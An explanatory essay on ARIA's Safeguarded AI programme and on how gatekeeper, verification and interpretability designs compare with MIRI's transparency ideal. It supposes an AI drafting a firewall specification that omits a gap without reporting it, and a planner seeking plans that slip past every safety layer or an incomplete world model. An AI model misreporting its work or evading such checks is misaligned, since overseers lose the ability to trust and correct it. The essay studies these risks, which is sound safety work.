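In June 2025 ARIA opened the competition for the £18m. The organisation had to be in the UK and have excellent computer security, a board devoted to the public interest and at least £3.6m from other funders. Companies and universities couldn't host the work, though they could set up a separate non-profit. Applicants had up to 40 pages to explain how they would run the organisation and up to 10 for the technical research. ARIA was rightly worried about misuse, because an AI that can reliably meet any specification can also meet a harmful one.

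Applications were due on 1 October 2025, but ARIA never made the award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple said he had told colleagues that they would more likely than not choose nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop, and the chief executive agreed.

Dalrymple's reason was that he now expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary skills soon without a dedicated team. Each of the last four or five frontier models had exceeded his expectations for capability, as had measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. ARIA's call had asked applicants to predict how much of their progress would come from general improvements in AI. By November, Dalrymple thought a large part of it would.

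Later results support him on the search for proofs. In 2026 a general-purpose model proved every theorem in the VeriContest benchmark, although no specialist organisation had trained it to do so. There is much less evidence that general models will learn to write an accurate world model of a power grid, or to train a controller that a verifier can certify. Progress in AI also won't create the secure facility or the independent board, which ARIA had considered important enough to take up most of the application.

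### Dangerous AI outside the gate

Early in 2026 ARIA also cancelled the second phase of work on cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment or operations. It had planned to choose two to four fields in July 2026 and have teams deliver products or real trials by the end of 2027. First-phase projects could finish as scheduled, and ARIA considered extending a few that had done exceptionally well.

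ARIA gave a different reason this time. It had wanted to demonstrate a way of deploying AI much less risky than a general-purpose chat service. The plan assumed that companies might not make dangerous dual-use AI, which can help attackers as well as defenders, openly available. ARIA said the pace of progress had proved this assumption false.

A gatekeeper checks only the actions that pass through it. If a water company puts its own AI behind one, an attacker can still use a different AI to break into the company's computers. The gatekeeper would be just as useful for preventing the company's own AI from overdosing the water with chemicals, so ARIA's reason is not an argument against using one for that purpose. But it does mean that a successful demonstration would have protected the public from dangerous AI less than Dalrymple had hoped in 2024.

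Dalrymple then became the programme's technical advisor. Nora Ammann, who had helped run it as technical specialist since before its launch, succeeded him as director. ARIA said the contracts, funding and objectives of the teams building the tools would not change.

In her revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann added that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. In the game above, this means p has fallen. When p is below 56%, each power does better with unconstrained AI, even though both would prefer that everyone use gatekeepers. Ammann therefore turned to what she calls societal resilience, which includes making software and infrastructure harder to attack. A country that secures its own water system benefits whatever its rivals do, so it doesn't have to wait for an agreement.

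### Tools and cybersecurity

Ammann's thesis redirects the £18m to the tools. Current software for formal proofs was designed for human users, and she wants a version for many AI agents working in parallel. Each agent would have its own copy of a shared database of models, specifications and proofs. The database would store a theorem only after checking its proof, and would also record failed attempts. Other software would help people find the decisions and assumptions that need human review.

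The applications now start with cybersecurity, for which ARIA offered £20m in May 2026. It planned to fund three to six "Blue Teams" to build important software with machine-checked proofs of its security, and one independent "Red Team" to attack that software. In each eight-week cycle, the Blue Teams build for six weeks, the Red Team attacks for one, and everyone uses the last week to study the results and choose a harder target.

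ARIA argues that proof could give defenders a lasting advantage. Defenders currently have to protect every way into a system, while an attacker needs only one. Most attacks on code rely on an input that makes a program do something its designers didn't intend. If a proof covers every possible input, the attacker has no such input to find. Dalrymple had suggested starting with a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose connections once ran on dedicated wires but now often use the internet.

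The argument covers only what ARIA calls "pure cyber", which excludes employees who give away their passwords, badly configured systems, supplies that have been tampered with, and attacks that exploit physical signals from a chip. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so most of the losses would remain even with perfect proofs. A proof may also rely on a specification that omits a real method of attack. The Red Team can watch the Blue Teams' work throughout, which gives it a good chance of finding such omissions.

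Cybersecurity suits formal proof because people made the rules that programs follow. The verified helicopter software from HACMS, which was led by Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, had also already withstood skilled attackers. The new plan is therefore more likely to succeed than the old one, but its success would be weaker evidence that people can write a world model of a hospital or an economy. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to physical systems and scientific models later, as AI and the tools improve.

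### What the funded teams have delivered

ARIA's most detailed example is SAILS, a project on pharmaceutical supply chains led by the chief executive and chief technology officer of HASH, a start-up. The team interviewed more than 80 people working in these supply chains, built a library and mathematical models of the processes, and identified the most promising uses for Safeguarded AI. As of June 2026, it was working with industrial partners to build and test products. ARIA reported no savings, faster deliveries or safety guarantees from a system in use. The interviews suggest that people in the industry were interested enough to talk, but not that they would buy a gatekeeper.

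ARIA funded 22 theory projects, according to its list of June 2026. Together they were supposed to produce a single dissertation-length definition of the languages for models, specifications and proofs. Under the original timetable, the definition was to be handed over in September 2026 and the software finished a year later. That September, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed at least seven theory projects as closed, which may mean only that their grants had ended. ARIA also paid six teams from fields such as economics, law and philosophy to study how society should govern these systems.

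In November 2026 ARIA was still promising on its funding page to announce the winners of that year's cybersecurity call "in the coming months" and was accepting applications from more Blue Teams. Work was due to start on 1 September, so the Red Team could have completed at most one round of attacks by November.

ARIA cancelled the applications before anyone had put a gatekeeper in charge of a power grid or a clinical trial, so the cancellations are weak evidence about whether the architecture works. They are better evidence about its timing, because Dalrymple's plan allowed up to 15 years for gatekeepers to make the world safer, but the assumption that dangerous AI might stay restricted lasted only about two years. The cancellations also raise doubts about demand from governments, since the programme's director now thinks a timely agreement is less likely. Demand from businesses remains mostly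 untested, because the second phase would have tested it.

### How much the programme trusts its AI

The cybersecurity call states that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", because a small checker can confirm a proof regardless of who or what found it. Ammann is more cautious in her thesis, published the same month. She writes that what the programme can gain from AI still depends on how aligned and reliable the AI is. She lists as an open question whether to assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

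Her caution is justified, because besides writing proofs, the AI agents will help write specifications and world models and point out which assumptions people should examine. Suppose an AI drafts the specification for a firewall, leaves out one kind of message, and doesn't mention the gap in its summary for the engineer. The checker will accept the proof, and an attacker who knows about the gap can get in.

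The original plan offered some protection against this, because the AI that helped with specifications was to be no more capable than a person, while the most powerful system was to be kept isolated. Without an organisation to enforce that separation, teams will probably use the best commercial models for both jobs. They could have models from different companies check each other's specifications, though models trained on similar data may miss the same things. The Red Team might also find the gap, but ARIA expects that team to depend heavily on AI as well.

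## How much of MIRI's ideal these designs keep

In 2017 MIRI asked developers to understand an AI system's thinking while they were building it. None of the later designers tried to meet that demand in full. Some borrowed ideas from MIRI and others reached similar aims independently, but the designs that draw most on MIRI's work aren't the ones that come closest to its ideal. Guaranteed safe AI uses mathematics that MIRI's researchers helped to develop, yet it doesn't require anyone to understand the AI. Cognitive emulation draws less on MIRI's work but comes closer to what MIRI wanted.

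### Where the ideas came from

Conjecture did not claim to have invented the ideas behind cognitive emulation. It said Chris Olah and Ought had proposed similar ones, as had MIRI and the alignment researchers John Wentworth and Paul Christiano "to a certain degree". Olah studies what networks compute, Ought divided reasoning into steps that people could supervise, and a CoEm would need both. MIRI's influence is clearest in the purpose, since Conjecture also wanted careful people to use a limited system to end what both organisations called the "acute risk period".

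Dalrymple and colleagues give seven central examples of guaranteed safe AI, none of them MIRI's work: the research programmes of Christian Szegedy, Jeannette Wing, Sanjit Seshia, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark with Steve Omohundro, David Dalrymple, and Yoshua Bengio. All eight co-wrote the paper, so the list shows which of their own programmes they thought belonged together, but it is little evidence of who influenced them.

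Dalrymple and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by MIRI's Soares and Yudkowsky and two co-authors on corrigibility, the property of letting people correct or shut down an AI. They cite it as an attempt to specify something that makes a system safer without ensuring that it is safe. They also cite Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher associated with MIRI, among several sources for modelling people as a set of possible behaviours. Joar Skalse, one of their two lead authors, had earlier worked with MIRI's Scott Garrabrant on how training can give a system different goals from the ones its developers specified.

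The Open Agency Architecture of 2022 draws more on MIRI's work. davidad wanted an "infra-Bayesian" world model, Kosoy's term for a model that uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. He compared the advantage to that of interval arithmetic, which Soares had used in 2018 to illustrate the transparency MIRI wanted. He also pointed out that many people had discovered such sets independently, and that Christiano, Yudkowsky and two others had used them in a 2013 result. For the safety specification, he hoped to use work by Garrabrant and Andrew Critch on "boundaries", roughly the lines that separate a person or group from its surroundings.

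However, davidad rejected one of MIRI's main research interests. MIRI studied agents that are part of the world they reason about, because it thought theories that put the agent outside the world break down. davidad thought a theory of such agents was probably necessary for a permanent solution to alignment, but for a temporary system he preferred to draw a sharp line between the AI and the world, because he expected Kosoy's fuller theory to produce policies that violated conservative safety conditions.

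He took the division of labour from Eric Drexler, whom he thanks in the 2024 paper. Bengio came to the same family of designs from mainstream machine learning, and readable networks grew out of Olah's field, the study of network internals.

### Five conditions

The table compares each design, as its proponents describe it, with five conditions drawn from the list that MIRI (2017) published.

| MIRI's condition | Cognitive emulation | Guaranteed safe AI | Scientist AI | Readable networks |
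|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can account for all the important computation | Partly: the steps, but not the models inside them | No | Partly: the theories, but not the network that weighs them | Partly: very small tasks, or one layer |
| They state and check their assumptions | Partly | They state them, but checking is hard | They state them, but can't yet check some | No |
| They make only changes that preserve understanding | Intended | Changes must preserve the guarantee | Changes must preserve the safety argument | Partly |
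| The system has minimal capabilities | Partly: a human-level ceiling | Not required | No, but it has minimal agency | Not intended |
| They choose the design for ease of alignment from the start | Yes | The architecture, but not the AI inside it | Yes | They choose it for readability |

**Accounting for the computation.** The designers of a CoEm could explain why the steps of a literature review come in a certain order, but not what happens inside a model call. Conjecture's standard was lower than MIRI's, and allowed a system to contain some Magic as long as people could still put bounds on the system's capabilities and consequences. That may be reasonable if each call does very little. But if GPT-6 Astra can do mathematics that would take a person half an hour without writing anything down, most of the powerful computation could be inside calls that nobody can explain.

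The guarantee in guaranteed safe AI can hold even if no one can interpret the core AI. A Scientist AI would write its theories in a form people can read, but the networks that find and weigh those theories would do most of the difficult computation. Sparse transformers can be explained more completely than the other designs, on tasks such as closing a quotation mark. Steerling's concept layer explains only the last part of the model's computation.

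**Assumptions.** Guaranteed safe AI comes closest to MIRI's ideal in how it handles assumptions. Anyone with a thermometer can test the engineers' assumptions about the chemical tank, but assumptions about an epidemic or a crowd are much harder to check. MIRI also wanted developers to state the assumptions behind a system's *effectiveness*, which a safety proof may not cover. For example, a warehouse robot that never moves can satisfy a rule against collisions while doing no useful work.

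Bengio's 2026 theorem has clearly stated conditions, but its strength depends on how correlated a network's mistakes are, which nobody has measured. Conjecture would have developers label their Magic. It also stated its assumption that human institutions can manage human-level machines, but gave no way to test that assumption before deployment. Readable networks provide evidence that someone could use in a safety argument, but not the argument itself.

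MIRI ruled out any modification that would leave developers unable to explain the system. Conjecture wanted to add abilities by writing and connecting understood parts, which is close to MIRI's rule. In practice, though, a programmer using Tactics can switch to a stronger language model without changing the rest of the program. Under guaranteed safe AI, developers may retrain the core AI however they like, provided the new version passes verification. The proof about the tank would cover any replacement network whose output stayed within the limits.

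Bengio forbids developers to choose between versions of a Predictor based on what happens after people use its forecasts. This rule would restrict developers about as severely as MIRI's, but it protects a statistical argument and doesn't help anyone understand the network. Sparse training removes most of a network's connections again after every step, so its sparse structure survives training. Steerling kept less of its structure because instruction training increased the overlap between its named and unnamed concepts.

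**Capabilities.** Conjecture set its ceiling by what human institutions can handle, whereas MIRI's minimum depends on the task. A system that had to invent a new technology might need to be superhuman at engineering but could be incompetent at everything else. MIRI would allow the superhuman engineering and exclude any skill the task didn't require. Conjecture would rule out the superhuman engineering but allow unnecessary skills that stayed under its ceiling.

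Guaranteed safe AI has no such limit on capability. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler divides the work among several roles but stresses that a "large, arbitrarily-capable" model could fill any of them. Dalrymple and colleagues do suggest keeping the AI that searches for proofs below human level, and Dalrymple has also suggested limiting how far ahead the main system plans, perhaps to a few decades. Bengio wants a Scientist AI to be at least as smart as the agents it monitors, so its intelligence can't be minimal. He tries to minimise its ability and inclination to act instead. Readable networks are weak only because making a network readable takes a lot of resources, and their developers would like them to be stronger.

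**Alignment from the start.** Conjecture and Bengio both designed for safety from the start, although Conjecture's Tactics uses ordinary commercial models and Bengio's short-term plan was to fine-tune one. In guaranteed safe AI, developers choose the surrounding architecture early but can put almost any AI inside it. The developers of readable networks designed them so that people could read them, which would help with alignment but doesn't achieve it.

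MIRI expected success to require all of these conditions, so none of the four designs meets its standard. Even with a perfect list of assumptions, a guaranteed safe system would still contain a powerful planner that nobody could explain, and MIRI argued that such a component might be working on a problem nobody had assigned.

### What MIRI's researchers said about similar plans

In July 2022 Soares reviewed many alignment proposals of the time in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. He wrote before Conjecture announced cognitive emulation and davidad published his architecture, so his objections apply to these two designs only where they share an idea with an older plan. He also warned that he was arguing with imaginary versions of other researchers and had probably misunderstood some of them.

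Soares judged each plan by whether it would survive a "sharp left turn". He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will start to work in many new fields, while whatever kept it aligned in training will not work there. He compares this to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who had more children, but people invented birth control once they were intelligent enough.

Drexler proposed dividing AI into separate services, none of which would pursue long-term goals of its own. Soares replied that either the services would "fail to capture the heart of intelligence" and be useless for the purpose, or one of them would contain enough AGI to bring back the whole alignment problem. The same objection applies to Conjecture's proposal. The parts of a literature-review system that sort abstracts and average numbers will never invent a technology that ends the acute risk period.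 If developers add a part that can, they will have to explain what that part is doing.

The same dilemma matters less if people don't need AGI to end the risk. Drexler hoped that people using narrow AI could end it themselves. Soares thought this would be too slow, because someone else would build an undivided system and destroy the world first. Readers of Conjecture's proposal raised the same objection.

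Another plan was to train a second network to report what the first had learned. Soares thought this could fail in two ways. The first network might gain abilities through something other than gradient descent, much as people gained most of their technology through culture rather than genes, so developers couldn't simply train bad behaviour away. It might also develop concepts that the second network couldn't interpret. If the second network could interpret them, it would itself be a powerful mind, and developers would have to make sure its reports were honest.

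Steerling has a version of this problem with its concepts, because Guide Labs chose all the named ones in advance. A more capable successor that discovered a new idea would have to represent it among the unnamed concepts or in the remainder, which are the parts an inspector is least able to read.

Soares was also doubtful about training an AI to be truthful. He argued that it would be easier to build an AI that makes as much diamond as possible, because diamond is just carbon atoms in a particular arrangement, while truthfulness depends on what the operators understand, which omissions are honest and which ways of explaining an unfamiliar idea count as manipulation. He asked why truthfulness should survive the sharp left turn when other trained traits would not. Bengio has since given a partial answer, arguing that training a Predictor without any reward for the effects of its answers does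 little to create goals that would compete with accuracy. His theorem doesn't cover a Predictor that someone has turned into an agent.

Soares was friendlier to interpretability and wanted people to put more effort into it. He thought it would solve the central problem only if the tools still worked on a very capable AGI, if people could aim that AGI at a concept of their choice, and if the tools gave them enough understanding to do so. He doubted all three conditions and expected interpretability mainly to strengthen some other plan.

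Soares liked Wentworth's proposal best. He doubted that it would work but thought it addressed the real problem. The proposal assumes that the world itself makes certain concepts useful to any mind. If so, people might be able to find familiar concepts inside an unfamiliar AI. davidad's plan also relies on such concepts, which he expects to make formal specifications short enough for people to understand.

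A month before Soares's review, Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. For one of them, which applies directly to gatekeepers, he argued that no AI output would be both powerful enough to end the danger and simple enough for people to check before using it. A proof certificate avoids part of this objection because no person has to follow the proof. But people would still have to judge whether the world model and specification were right, and both might be enormous for an output that powerful.

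MIRI has since also lost confidence in its own route. In 2023 it put policy and public communication ahead of research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent human extinction. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Soares and Yudkowsky thought humanity should look for ways to enhance human intelligence before attempting alignment, and their 2025 book called for a worldwide halt. A design could therefore meet more of the 2017 conditions than any of these four designs does and still not change their advice.

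### Whether a guarantee can replace understanding

davidad accepted much of Soares's description. He agreed that one part of his architecture would contain "enough AGI" to be dangerous, but he expected formal specifications and verification to keep it on its task. He also didn't mind the charge that he was avoiding the central problem, if that problem was to build an AI to which humanity could defer forever. He thought people would eventually need to solve it, but that there might not be time before someone built AGI.

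A commenter answered that the central problem was the less ambitious one of building a system that gains knowledge people don't have and uses it for some impressive task without killing anyone. davidad replied that his world model would mostly organise science people already know, and that the new ideas would come in engineering.

This is probably the most important disagreement between them. If existing science is enough, experts can check the world model against what they know, and a verifier can check an invention they don't understand. If the AI has to discover new biology to finish the task, the experts will be checking theories that no person has studied. The case for leaving the AI unexplained is therefore much stronger for a power grid than for a new medicine.

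davidad also argued that verification makes it unnecessary to know *why* an AI might misbehave. Researchers have many theories about how training could produce bad goals, but a proof about the system's behaviour rules out the bad behaviour whatever its cause. This is correct within the world model. MIRI wanted developers to understand the planner partly because it might do something outside their model, and a proof can't help them there.

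His remedy is to require a plan to succeed in every model in a large set. Suppose the set contains three models of a factory, and a plan must have at least a 90% chance of being safe in each. A harmless plan scores 97%, 96% and 95%, so it passes. A harmful plan scores 99%, 99% and 20%, because only the third model represents the chemical it would release. It fails, even though it scores higher than the harmless plan in the first two models. If the engineers had left out the third model, the harmful plan would have passed.

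Adding models makes it harder for a harmful plan to pass, but it can also rule out every useful plan. For example, if a fourth model allowed heat to make the equipment fly apart at any moment, no plan could reach 90%. The set has to expose any trick the AI finds while still letting some useful plan pass.

The commenter who had warned about adversarial pressure on davidad's theorem applied the idea to a task that Soares also mentions. The task is to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate and do nothing else. People would write a world model ranging from quantum chemistry to strawberries and plates, and an untrusted AI would search for a policy and a proof that the policy did only this. The commenter listed the obvious difficulty that finding such a policy "is essentially the task of building and aligning an AGI".

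Dalrymple and colleagues also describe an alternative to their own approach, in which researchers extract a readable policy from an opaque network and prove that the policy itself is safe. This would keep much more of MIRI's ideal, because people would understand the part that makes the decisions. It might also be harder, just as understanding a chess program is harder than understanding the rules of chess. So far, MIPS has extracted programs only for very small tasks.

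They also argue that partial successes are useful and that several layers of protection are better than one. This is a good reason to use readable networks, written reasoning and gatekeepers together in a hospital or a factory, where people can survive a mistake and correct it. The layers help most when they fail for different reasons. But MIRI was concerned with a system whose first serious mistake people might not be able to survive or correct, and an intelligent planner would look for a plan that gets past all the layers.

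MIRI's demand for a full account is safer in that case, but nobody has shown how to meet it, and MIRI gave up its own attempt. davidad's alternative at least has parts that researchers can build and test separately. The commenter on his plan thought that if the set of models works as davidad hopes, someone should be able to show it working on a much smaller problem. According to the commenter, davidad agreed and had such a demonstration on his list.
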